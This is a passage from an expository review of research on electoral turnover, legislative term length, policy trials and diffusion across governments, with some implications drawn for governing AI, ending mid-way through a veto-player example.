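Suppose several hundred mayors stand for re-election, and some win with 50.3 per cent of the vote while others lose with 49.7. Rain on polling day could have reversed many of these results, so the two groups of towns should on average be alike in wealth, debt and how well their mayors had governed. If their schools or finances then diverge, the change of mayor is the likely cause. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

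Too few elections are that close for a direct comparison, so researchers include less close ones and allow for the margin. Let *X* be the challenger's lead over the incumbent, which is negative when the incumbent wins. Let *T* be 1 if the challenger wins and 0 otherwise, and let Δ*Y* be the change in some outcome after the election. Researchers then fit

Δ*Y* = α + β<sub>1</sub>*X* + β<sub>2</sub>*XT* + γ*T* + ε

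This equation fits one straight line to the elections that incumbents won and another to those they lost. The term ε stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The estimated effect of defeat is γ, the gap between the two lines at *X* = 0, where the vote is tied.

Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats is unreliable if incumbents can rig the count, because the narrow winners may be the rulers willing to cheat. Rigging should produce too many narrow wins and too few narrow defeats, so researchers compare the number of each. They also check that the outcome they are studying did not already differ between the two groups before the election. Even if the comparison passes both checks, its results strictly apply only to close elections, and a government that loses by a landslide may leave its successor with very different conditions.

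### National elections since 1946

Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, applied this design to 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018 (671 presidential and 1,817 parliamentary). In a parliamentary election, they counted a defeat when the party with the most seats lost first place. This usually coincides with a change of government, but in Denmark in 2011 the Venstre party kept the most seats and lost the premiership.

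For each election, the study took the average of an outcome over the next four years and subtracted its level in the year before the vote. The economic index combines growth in GDP per head, inflation, unemployment and trade as a share of GDP. The general index also includes the UN's human development index (income, schooling and life expectancy) and experts' ratings of democracy.

| Outcome | Effect of the incumbent's defeat, in standard deviations | p-value |
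|---|---|---|
| Economic index | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| Growth in GDP per head | 0.04 | 0.841 |
| Lower inflation | 0.43 | 0.012 |
| Lower unemployment | 0.22 | 0.101 |
| Trade | 0.25 | 0.028 |
| Human development | 0.20 | 0.173 |
| Democracy | 0.19 | 0.043 |
| General index | 0.28 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if defeat made no difference. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move the median country to about the 61st percentile, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, which is a large effect for a single election. Most of the gain came from lower inflation and more trade, while growth barely changed. The trade estimate also depends on the data source, falling from 0.25 to 0.18 with World Trade Organization figures and to 0.06 with figures from a French research centre.

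The gains took time. They were small in the first year and grew until the third.

Marx and colleagues found no surplus of narrow wins in the sample as a whole. They did find one among elections that experts had rated as not free and fair, but the results held without those elections. The results also held when the team halved or doubled the range of margins, followed countries for up to ten years, or left out each region and decade in turn. The democracy ratings call for more caution, since experts may rate a country's democracy higher precisely because the government lost. Without these ratings, the effect on the general index rises to 0.35.

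Incumbents who barely survive may be unusually poor ones, in which case close elections would exaggerate the benefit of removing the average government. To test this, the team looked at incumbents who were in trouble partly because of unfavourable world oil prices, which were largely outside their control. Defeat still helped, by 0.13 to 0.19. A different method, covering challengers who won by up to ten points, gave 0.16 to 0.18. These estimates are probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary defeat than 0.28.

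The effect looks larger after presidential elections (0.37) than after parliamentary ones (0.22), and larger where courts and legislatures constrain the executive weakly (0.33) than where they do so strongly (0.15). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal or quite far apart. If the second difference is real, 0.15 is the relevant figure for most established democracies.

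### Why countries did better

Taken together, spending, taxes and debt changed by 0.21 standard deviations more after a government's defeat than after a narrow win, although this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Some new governments spent more and others less, and their changes seem to have suited local conditions. Where inflation had been high before the election, a defeat lowered it by 0.92 standard deviations, and where it had been low there was almost no effect. A defeat lowered unemployment by 0.71 standard deviations where it had been high and by 0.04 where it had been low. The tendency of high inflation to fall by itself cannot explain the fall in inflation after a defeat, because the comparison is with narrowly re-elected governments in countries where inflation was high too.

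This is the closest the study comes to evidence of adaptation. It fits the earlier calculation, in which a change of government is worth more when a larger share of the inherited policies is failing. The data do not record beliefs, so this is not direct evidence of policy learning.

Experts also rated corruption lower, by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations depending on the measure. The gap widened over the term, whereas it should have appeared at once if experts had simply been giving new governments the benefit of the doubt. A count of corruption incidents also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

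Marx and colleagues think incentives explain much of this. A new leader has a reputation to build, whereas voters have already made up their minds about one who has governed for years. An incumbent who wins narrowly may also expect to lose next time and stop trying. The estimate compares performance after incumbents lose with performance after they win, so some of the apparent benefit of defeat may be decline under incumbents who stayed in office. One of the paper's examples is Brazil, where Dilma Rousseff won re-election in 2014 by about three points. Inflation then rose quickly, a corruption scandal unfolded, and Congress removed her in 2016.

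The researchers found little sign that the winning challengers were more capable than the incumbents they beat or held different views. Challengers who had governed within the previous ten years did about as well as those who had not. If the benefit comes mainly from effort, it may carry over less well to AI. A government that tries harder to bring down inflation can use what finance ministries have known for decades, but no ministry has comparable experience of controlling advanced AI.

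### When the staff change as well

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, used the same design on mayoral elections in Brazil and found that turnover did harm. Brazilian mayors have many jobs to give out. According to the paper, about a third of municipal employees, including a third of the teachers in municipal schools, work on contracts at the municipal government's discretion. The municipality can also transfer tenured teachers between schools, and 60 per cent of head teachers are political appointees.

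New parties used these powers. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, by Akhtari and colleagues, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party had taken over, and that the hiring came within the first few months. The American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022) reports that test scores a year after the election fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for fourth-graders and 0.05 for eighth-graders. A sample fourth-grader in the middle of the range would drop about three places in a hundred, which is a small loss for one child but matters across a whole town.

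The best evidence that staff changes were responsible comes from state and private schools in the same towns, which mayors do not control. A change of party had no effect on scores there. If the new mayor had harmed the local economy, or a bitter campaign had distracted families, scores in those schools should have fallen too.

In *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, Gallegos (2023) reproduced the main results of the analysis, with minor computational differences that did not change the conclusions. After further tests, Gallegos described the effects of turnover on service quality as "weakly negative", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

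Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that defeated mayors, like their successors, reshuffle staff in the weeks before they leave office, and that public services suffer. An orderly handover would therefore need rules for the outgoing government as well as the incoming one.

### How both findings can be true

National governments, unlike mayors, control trade and monetary policy. A new president can end high inflation with a few decisions and the help of perhaps a hundred officials. A school's results depend on a head teacher and staff who know the pupils, and a new mayor can easily break up that team. The two studies also measured different things, so subtracting 0.08 from 0.28 does not give a net benefit. The 0.28 is relative to the variation in how countries fare, and the 0.08 is relative to the variation between children.

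Protection for public employees matters at least as much. Marx and colleagues found no damage to the quality of national bureaucracies after a defeat, and if anything a slight improvement. Akhtari and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko that found a change of party in American city halls had no effect on public goods. American cities differ from Brazilian ones in many ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one between schools in the same Brazilian town, but it supports the same explanation.

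Timing may explain some of the gap. The Brazilian scores come from a year after the election, when the national gains were still small. A reorganisation that disrupts a school for one year could have a different measured effect over four years.

A new government needs few people to decide to start or stop treating AI as a safety problem, but testing a new model before its release takes engineers who know the equipment and the companies. A regulator that loses thirty of them in a month is in much the same position as the Brazilian schools that lost staff after an election. If the Brazilian results are a guide, a country that protects its technical staff from dismissal could change its government without much of this disruption.

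### Longer terms and legislators' effort

In classic models by the economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986), shorter terms make politicians work harder, because they face voters sooner. Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, found the opposite in Argentina.

When democracy returned in 1983, Argentines elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. The constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so half the members had to serve a short first term. The parties divided their members into two matched groups without knowing which would get the longer term. On 20 January 1984, officials drew lots in public to decide which group would serve four years and which would serve two. For almost two years, both groups served together and faced the same bills.

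Deputies with four-year terms did more on all six measures in the study, and four of the differences were clearly significant. They attended about 3 per cent more floor sessions and 12 per cent more committee meetings, and signed at least 14 per cent more committee bills. About twice as many of their own bills became law.

The gap does not seem to be explained by deputies with two-year terms campaigning for their coming election. If it were, it should have widened in the second year and among deputies from distant provinces, who had to travel furthest to campaign. Dal Bó and Rossi found no clear pattern of either kind. The gap also did not look like sulking among deputies who had drawn two-year terms, which should have faded within months.

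They concluded that deputies treat effort as an investment. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass after introduction, and only a quarter of these deputies won re-election. Suppose that mastering a subject takes a deputy 30 units of effort and brings one unit of credit a month, starting after eleven months and lasting for as long as the deputy stays in office. On a two-year term, the deputy can expect 13 units plus a one-in-four chance of another 48, or 25 in total, which is less than the effort required. On a four-year term, the total is 37 plus 12, or 49, which is more than the effort required. A deputy who is certain of re-election can expect 61 even on a two-year term, so term length should not affect the decision. The data are broadly consistent with this, because term length mattered less to deputies who had been high on their party's list and were therefore safer.

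The Argentine Senate held a similar draw in 2001, for terms of two, four or six years. In the first two years, senators with six-year terms introduced 81 per cent more bills than those with four-year terms and got 64 per cent more passed, though attendance did not differ significantly. Neither group was campaigning yet, which is further evidence against campaigning as the cause. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011), the published version of the work, combined the separate measures into one index of effort and again found that longer terms raised it.

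American evidence points the same way, but less consistently. After each redrawing of district boundaries, Arkansas, Illinois and Texas elect their whole state senates at once and use lotteries to decide which senators serve two years and which serve four. *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2016) compared the two groups during the first two years of their terms. Abstentions here include any roll-call vote on which a senator voted neither yes nor no.

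| Senate and session | Abstentions, two-year term | Abstentions, four-year term | Bills introduced, two-year term | Bills introduced, four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

Only the Texas differences in abstentions and the Arkansas difference in bills are significant at the 5 per cent level. In 1993, Texas did not hold its draw until late March, eleven weeks into the session. The two groups of senators abstained about equally often before the draw and diverged only afterwards, which is good evidence that term length caused the gap.

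Senators with short terms were no closer politically to their districts than those with longer terms in any of the states. Titiunik measured this by ranking senators from liberal to conservative by their votes, ranking districts by how they had voted, and calculating the distance between the two rankings. In Illinois, senators with short terms raised more than twice as much money in the six months before the election, about $239,000 on average compared with $102,000.

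These studies measure effort much better than results. One Argentine deputy introduced 123 bills, of which one passed, while another introduced a single bill and got it through. Passing more laws also doesn't necessarily mean that a legislature has adapted better. None of the studies tested very long terms, and beyond some length the loss of accountability presumably outweighs the extra effort.

### Popular governors and risky reforms

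Legislators who work hard may still avoid anything new. The formal models differ on whether the wish for re-election makes leaders too cautious or too reckless. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann (2021) studied this question using US state welfare policy from 1978 to 2007. For much of that period, states needed a federal waiver to change the rules of the main cash benefit for poor families. Waivers were rare at first, but the federal government approved 83 in President Clinton's first term. A 1996 law then let states write most of the rules themselves, including some that no state had tried, such as new work requirements and penalties for breaking them.

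Bernecker and colleagues counted as experiments both waiver applications, whether or not the federal government approved them, and later changes to state rules. Among governors who could run again, those with strong electoral support experimented less than those with weak support. Term-limited governors experimented more than those seeking re-election, and they experimented more if they had strong support.

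These findings support the models in which fear of failure holds leaders back. They count against the prediction that leaders whom voters consider competent will gamble on ambitious reforms, at least in this field.

Governors' popularity was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than that from Argentina or from close elections. The researchers compared each state with itself over time and controlled for national changes, the state's own trend, the governor's ideology, the make-up of the legislature and what neighbouring states were doing. But a governor may still be popular because the state is doing well, which also gives the state less reason to change its welfare rules. The study also counts attempts at reform, which teach little unless someone measures the results.

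If the pattern holds for AI, popular governments that hope for another term would be the least likely to try new rules. Closer elections and term limits would encourage them to experiment, though a leader in a final term also has less to fear from voters if the experiment fails.

### Governments that fall often

Economists have long associated slow growth with coups and yearly cabinet collapses, which are less orderly than defeat at a scheduled election. Alberto Alesina, Sule Özler, Nouriel Roubini and Phillip Swagel (1996) studied 113 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that growth was significantly lower in countries and periods where governments were likely to collapse. Ari Aisen and Francisco José Veiga (2013) studied 169 countries from 1960 to 2004 and estimated that one additional change of cabinet a year reduces annual growth in GDP per head by about 2.4 percentage points, mainly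 by slowing productivity growth.

Causation may run from slow growth to instability, because recessions bring governments down. Alesina and his colleagues addressed this by estimating two equations together, one for growth and one for the chance of collapse, so that each could affect the other. That requires a variable that affects growth only by making governments fall, and it is hard to think of one that certainly does. Aisen and Veiga used earlier values of their variables, which helps only if those values do not separately affect growth today. Neither method is as convincing as evidence from a lottery or a tied election. Nauro Campos and Jeffrey Nugent (2002) found that instability and slow growth tend to occur together, but found no evidence that instability slows growth in the long run once they allowed for differences in institutions.

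Frequent government collapses can also make legislation worse. Gabriele Gratton, Luigi Guiso, Claudio Michelacci and Massimo Morelli (2021) studied Italy, where the party system broke down in the early 1990s. Ministers and legislators who expected short careers had reason to pass laws quickly to look like reformers, since they would be gone before anyone could tell whether the laws worked. They passed more badly drafted laws, and the bureaucracy became less efficient. A government in this position could pass many AI laws without solving the problems they were meant to address.

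None of this conflicts with the benefits of voting a government out. Marx and colleagues also tested whether a second defeat soon after the first does harm. The benefits were, if anything, larger when the previous election had also removed a government, although the difference was not statistically significant. So the evidence against frequent change comes from coups and from cabinets that fell between elections, and there is little sign that voters do harm by removing two governments in a row.

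### Elections during a crisis

Most of these elections took place in fairly ordinary times. Marx and colleagues' nearest evidence on sudden shocks comes from the elections that followed the global economic crises of 1973, 1979 and 2007–08. Defeating the incumbent helped the economy more in those elections than in the full sample.

A study of France's 2020 municipal elections is less encouraging. The first round took place in March, two days before the first COVID-19 lockdown, which postponed the handover until late May and left many defeated mayors in charge of the response for two months. Max Schaub and three co-authors asked whether the disruption of changing mayors delayed the response, and Poliscidata's *Losing Mayors Linked to Higher COVID Deaths in Local Elections* reports a link between mayors' defeats and excess deaths.

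The two results are compatible if the speed of the crisis matters. After an oil shock, a new government has years to change course, and the benefits of defeat take about three years to appear in full. In an epidemic, the first weeks matter most, and a change of leadership takes up some of them. AI could cause problems of either kind. A new government would have time to handle a slow loss of office jobs better than the old one, but not a cyberattack in the week of the handover.

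No one has tested more frequent elections as a response to a shock. The lotteries in Argentina and the American states gave members of the same chamber terms of different lengths, while the chamber kept its usual timetable. Titiunik warns that if every member's term changed, legislators might deal with one another differently, with effects that can't be predicted from the lotteries. The existing evidence gives little support to the idea. If a country cut its terms from four years to two, voters would have to judge each new government before most of its benefits had appeared, and legislators would have less reason to master a difficult subject.

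None of these studies varied the speed of technical change either, and rapid change could also weaken the case for long terms. Dal Bó and Rossi found that experienced senators responded to longer terms as much as newcomers did, perhaps because expertise goes out of date and legislators have to keep renewing it. Suppose that, in the worked example, what the deputy learned stayed useful for only a year after the bill passed. The effort would then bring in 12 units on either term, well short of its cost of 30, so a longer term would make no difference. Legislators who had to relearn AI every year would depend heavily on permanent staff to do it for them, and new mayors in Brazil replaced such staff.

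## Whether governments learn from trials and from each other

Permanent staff who understand a subject are of little use if their findings never change a policy. For evidence to change a policy, somebody has to come across it and believe it, and an organisation has to act on it. If the change needs a law, a majority of legislators must also vote for it. Researchers have studied all of these steps, mostly with policies unrelated to AI, such as letters to taxpayers and health subsidies for children.

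### Brazilian mayors and a 45-minute talk

Few studies of learning measure what officials believe. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) did so in the first of its two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, read about early childhood development programmes and guessed how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole.

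Officials bid for a result using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Each had 100 tickets and stated the most they would give up. A tablet then drew a price at random and sold them the result only if the price was no higher than their bid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the result was worth to them. The average bid was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99 per cent of officials bid something. The price was usually zero, so 80 to 90 per cent of officials saw a result regardless of their bid, and the experiment also included those who were less keen.

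On average, officials' new estimates gave about two-thirds weight to their earlier guess and one-third to the study. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read of a gain of 0.1 would move to about 0.3. Officials did not, on average, discount results they disliked. But 28 per cent did not change their estimate at all, and 15 per cent moved away from the study's result. Some of this is an artefact of the tablet, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

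Officials gave larger studies more weight, though less than statistical theory recommends. The American study had 38 times as many participants as the one from Michigan. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given it 38 times as much weight, relative to their own guesses, as they gave the Michigan study, but they gave it only about five times as much.

The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. In late 2016, newly elected Brazilian mayors met in Brasília before taking office. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The letters are cheap, and in a Peruvian trial they had raised compliance by 10 per cent. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town sent reminders. In the control group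 32 per cent did, and attending the talk raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised it by only about 4 points.

The talk did not increase the use of another method, financial incentives for prompt payment, which suggests that it did more than draw mayors' attention to unpaid taxes. Mayors and their tax officials also changed their beliefs about the letters. But a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The two experiments also concerned different policies, so neither followed one piece of evidence from purchase to adoption.

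Mayors who could not run for reelection adopted the letters as readily as those who could. Fear of failure holds leaders back in some formal models, and apparently held back popular American governors, but it seems not to apply to a cheap and uncontroversial letter. To adopt policies of this kind, some mayors needed only the information provided in a short talk.

### Why American cities dropped changes that worked

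Unlike the Brazilian mayors, who heard about other people's trials, 30 American cities ran their own. Between 2015 and 2019 they ran 73 trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or text message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. The cities had an unusually easy chance to learn, because their staff helped to design the messages, lawyers and press officers cleared them in advance, and sending them cost little.

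For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos contacted every city department involved in 73 trials, starting in March 2021, and asked what it had done since the trial. The cities had adopted the tested change after 20 of the trials, or 27 per cent.

| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative result | 25% |
| Positive result, not statistically significant | 25% |
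| Positive and significant result | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| New message | 12% |
| Change to a message the city already sent | 67% |

The strength of the evidence had little effect on whether cities adopted a message after its trial. Even the difference in adoption between the messages with the smallest and largest effects could be due to chance. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, whereas researchers and practitioners who forecast the results had expected 11. Cities dropped two new messages that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

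DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is a small task because the letter already has a budget, a mailing date and somebody whose job is to send it. For a new letter, the city must first arrange all three. Cities that failed to adopt a new message sent nothing at all after the trial, rather than choosing another wording. Where a message already existed, evidence affected adoption. Cities adopted the change after nine of the ten trials with significant results, but after only five of the other eleven.

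The gap was just as large between trials within the same city, and it remained after controlling for the policy area and the seniority of the staff. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because departments that already sent letters were better run. The gap was also nearly the same for emails and other online messages, so postage was not the obstacle. Nobody assigned the existing messages at random, so some hidden difference could still contribute, but it would have to be very large to account for 55 points.

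If the effects lasted, adopting every successful change would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The cities achieved 0.89 points, about a third of that. For new messages, they achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement.

When the researchers asked city officials what would have helped, officials ranked priority from their leaders highest and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One described evaluation as an "extra" that staff did on top of their regular jobs. Keeping staff may also help. Cities adopted 33 per cent of changes when at least one person who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 per cent when all had left. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is consistent with the damage that staff turnover did in Brazilian schools.

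Cities may have learned more than their use of the exact message suggests. After 22 per cent of trials, staff said that the city had used the idea elsewhere or later run its own trials, and this was more common after significant results. DellaVigna and colleagues treat these self-reports as exploratory.

In Peter Hall's terms, cities readily changed the settings of policy instruments they already used but seldom adopted new ones. An AI regulator that already collects safety reports could probably add a question to the form easily. It would find it much harder to make a pilot of on-site inspections permanent, however good the results.

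### China's flattering trials

Chinese ministries routinely try a policy in a few places, called "experimentation points", often in several rounds, and then extend it to the whole country or let it lapse. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied this system from 1980 onwards and concluded that it has allowed experiments on an unparalleled scale, but that the lessons are biased.

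A working paper with the same title, Wang and Yang (2021), covers 633 experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average experiment lasted two and a quarter years, and 54 per cent became national policy. That is twice the rate in the American cities, but the comparison is biased in China's favour because the sample excludes local ideas that no ministry backed.

China's planning commission says trial sites "should be fairly representative". But in 81 per cent of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out. China tried carbon trading, for example, in seven of its most developed cities and provinces, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, before extending it nationwide in 2021. Politicians' careers explain nearly half of this bias. Local politicians with good promotion prospects were more likely to take part, and ministers' choices of site followed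 political patronage.

Local governments also made an unusual effort during trials. They spent almost 5 per cent more in the relevant field, and this extra spending did not recur when the policy went national.

Suppose a retraining scheme finds jobs for 12 in every 100 laid-off workers in rich counties, where a quarter of all laid-off workers live, but for only 2 in every 100 elsewhere. Nationally, it would place 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 in every 100. If a ministry tests the scheme only in rich counties, and officials there spend enough extra money to place another 3, the trial will show a figure of 15. If the scheme is worth its cost only above 6, the two biases together will lead the ministry to adopt a scheme that isn't worth its cost nationally.

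A careful ministry could allow for all this. To test whether ministries did, Wang and Yang looked at trials during which local governments happened to receive windfalls from land sales. A windfall is no evidence of whether a policy works, yet ministries were significantly more likely to extend those policies nationwide. They were also more likely to extend policies tried in rich places. After the national launch, places that resembled the trial sites benefited most.

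Ministries learned from these experiments, but some of what they learned was wrong. Any trial that relies on volunteers runs a similar risk. For example, a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, could mislead the regulator if only the best-prepared firms apply.

### Local invention under central control

In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 Chinese policies between 2004 and 2020. They found that about 80 per cent of new ideas started locally rather than in a ministry.

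How far a policy spread depended heavily on the official who devised it. When that official left the post, the rate at which places adopted the policy immediately fell by about 40 per cent. The departure did not make the policy any worse, so much of the earlier spread must have come from advocacy by someone with a career to advance. Officials competing for the same promotions were also less likely to copy each other. The working paper, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), notes that such rivals often govern economically similar places, which have the most to learn from each other.

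Since 2013 the central government has taken much more control over local policy. Its share of the policies that local governments carry out rose by about 30 per cent in the 2026 account, or 40 per cent in the working paper, and the average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures as before. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy directives word for word, and changes in promotion gave their officials good reason to do so. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative was about 8 per cent more likely to be promoted. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar advantage.

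Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from the centre suited local industry 18 to 22 per cent less well. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. The researchers estimate that the economic costs of centralisation have been more than four times its benefits. This rough estimate covers industrial policy and is weak evidence about fields such as AI safety, where a national rule may be worth more than a good local fit. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, found a related pattern in the earlier reform period, when changes from below were associated with faster productivity growth and changes from above with faster accumulation of capital, although neither link proves a cause.

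Central control made policies spread further and faster, but it also removed much of the local adjustment that might have shown officials that a policy did not suit their area.

### How laws spread between American states

American states can choose whether to copy each other's policies, and in 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory for the rest. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined how 602 state policies spread between the 1950s and the 2010s. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting a policy in a given year depended on which other states already had it. They compared four groups of states: those nearby, those with similar populations and economies, those that voted similarly in presidential elections, and those controlled by the same party.

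Until 2000, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy. In the 1970s, a state's odds of adopting a policy in a given year were about 43 per cent higher if the policy had spread among its neighbours much more than chance would explain than if it had spread evenly. The corresponding figure for states with similar votes was 11 per cent, and party control had no consistent effect. By the 2010s, neighbours still mattered as much as ever, at 52 per cent, but political similarity had become a stronger predictor. The figure was 62 per cent for states with similar votes and 90 per cent for states where the same party held the governorship and both chambers. For states with similar populations and economies, it changed little, from 26 per cent in the 1980s to 22 per cent in the 2010s.

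Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, illustrates the change. When the programme began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states nearly full federal funding to cover more people, and Democratic states accepted much sooner than Republican ones, even though a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit.

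These patterns are mostly descriptive. States under the same party may have similar voters who want the same laws. DellaVigna and Kim therefore added measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states, and party control remained the best predictor. They also followed states that moved from divided to single-party government. Before 2000 this change made no difference, but since then it has made states more likely to pass the governing party's laws and has had no effect on bipartisan ones.

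States also adopt policies faster than they used to. The average chance that a state would adopt a given policy in a given year rose from about 3 per cent in the early decades to 5 per cent recently. But the increase came from policies that reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years. The share of policies that reached more than 20 states in that time did not change, as one would expect if policies now spread quickly through one party's states and then stop.

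### Spread without learning

A policy can spread without changing what any policymaker believes, so the speed at which it spreads is not a measure of learning. States may face the same problem at the same time, compete for the same residents or take their bills from the same party. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked, but they found that party had become more important to the spread of both effective and ineffective policies in a smaller group that economists had evaluated.

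*Policy Diffusion through Elections* (Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2023) offers an unusually clear test of whether Japanese towns copy their neighbours. It examines municipal subsidies that make healthcare free or cheaper for children up to a certain age. Mayors tend to raise that age limit in the year before or after an election. Nearly all of Japan's municipalities elected their mayors on the same day in April 1947, for four-year terms, but deaths, resignations and mergers have since moved most of them to other dates. Neighbouring towns therefore vote at different times for reasons unrelated to health policy. This let the researchers see whether a town followed when its neighbour raised the limit because of the neighbour's own election.

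A municipality followed its neighbours only if its own limit was lower, and only around its own election. Neighbours had no effect in the middle two years of a mayor's term. Only mayors in their second or a later term behaved this way. Shigeoka and Watanabe cannot exclude learning, but they think competition is more likely, since a mayor who had discovered that the subsidy helped children would have no obvious reason to wait for an election.

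All but two of the municipalities expanded the subsidy between 2005 and 2015, yet it seems to have done little for children's health. Iizuka and Shigeoka's *Free for Children* found that free care led mainly to more low-value treatment and did not reduce avoidable hospital stays or improve health in the short or medium term. Parents presumably welcomed the money, so the policy had some benefit, but its spread is not evidence that towns had learned what works.

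When a law spreads faster, states can learn less from each other. Suppose a law takes three years to show results, and ten states adopt it. If one state adopts it each year, seven of the ten can look at the first state's results before they decide. If all ten adopt it within two years, no state will have results to look at. Fast adoption also leaves fewer states without the law for comparison, which makes it harder to find out whether the law worked. State laws on AI could spread this quickly, especially if legislators feel they have no time to wait.

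### The weakest link, and evidence that ages

In the everyday work of government, organisation limits learning more than information or beliefs do. The American cities had evidence from their own trials, in a form their staff understood, and faced no political obstacle, yet they still lost two-thirds of the possible gains. Information was easier to supply, since one talk changed what some Brazilian mayors did. Beliefs also changed, though less than they might have. In China, where organisation works better, the main problem is the information, because ministries turn flattering results into national policy.

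Partisanship is probably the greater obstacle when a change needs a contested law. The evidence is less direct, because no one has measured how many effective state laws fail to spread because the opposing party tried them first. It is also unclear how well the American pattern applies to countries with coalition governments or less polarised parties.

Delay does more harm when evidence goes out of date. If the yearly benefit of acting on a finding halves every *h* years because the technology it concerns keeps changing, a government that acts after *L* years gets a share 2<sup>−*L*/*h*</sup> of the benefit it would have had by acting at once.

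| Time for the benefit to halve | Acts after 6 months | Acts after 18 months | Acts after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 35% | 13% |
| 3 years | 89% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 years | 97% | 90% | 81% |

A city that is slow to act on a finding about reminder letters loses little as long as it eventually acts, because the finding may hold for decades. If a finding becomes half as useful within a year, most of its usefulness is lost after a delay of 18 months. METR estimates that the time horizon of AI agents doubles every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow nearly eightyfold during a Chinese experiment of average length. The results of a test of what models can do would be badly out of date by then, but the results of a test of whether delaying large transfers protects pensioners from fraud might still hold, because they depend mostly on how people behave.

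Better or faster studies would therefore do little by themselves. If a regulator needs a year to find staff and money for a new procedure, results that arrive three months sooner will mostly go unused until then. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that agencies consider whether they have the means to continue a procedure before they choose to test it. For AI, that would mean setting up the reporting system, the inspection team and the budget before anyone knows exactly what to look for, then using trials to adjust them. Some of that money would be wasted, since the evidence may show that a team was unnecessary.

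Some companies go further and use software that automatically switches every customer to whichever version of a web page performed best. A government could copy this by committing in advance to adopt any measure that passes a set test. This would remove the delay, but the test sites would have to be representative, or the government would adopt measures like the retraining scheme that worked only in rich counties. Each measure would also need an expiry date, because organisations that are slow to adopt routines are usually slow to drop them too.

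## Comparisons between countries facing sudden change

A policy trial takes months or years, and a government facing a sudden shock may not have that long. To find out which institutions respond fastest, political scientists have compared countries that met similar shocks with different constitutions, party systems and welfare states. These comparisons are weaker evidence than studies of lotteries or tied elections, because countries differ in many ways. But nobody can assign constitutions at random, so researchers have to rely on the differences that already exist.

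### How vetoes block change

In the best-known theory of why some political systems change policy less easily than others, Tsebelis (1995) argued that change becomes harder when a country has more veto players, when their aims differ more, and when each of them is more united. In Britain, a single governing party with a majority is normally the only veto player. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president.

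Suppose possible rules on AI range from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (a ban), and the current rule is at 20. Each veto player accepts a new rule if it is no further from that player's ideal than the current one is.

| Veto player | Ideal rule | Accepts, if the present rule is at 20 | Accepts, if the present rule slips to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party | 50 | 20 to 80 | 5 to 95 |
| Coalition partner | 40 | 20 to 60 | 5 to 75 |
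| Upper house | 25 | 20 to 30 | 5 to 45 |
| President | 10 | 0 to 20 | 5 to 15 |

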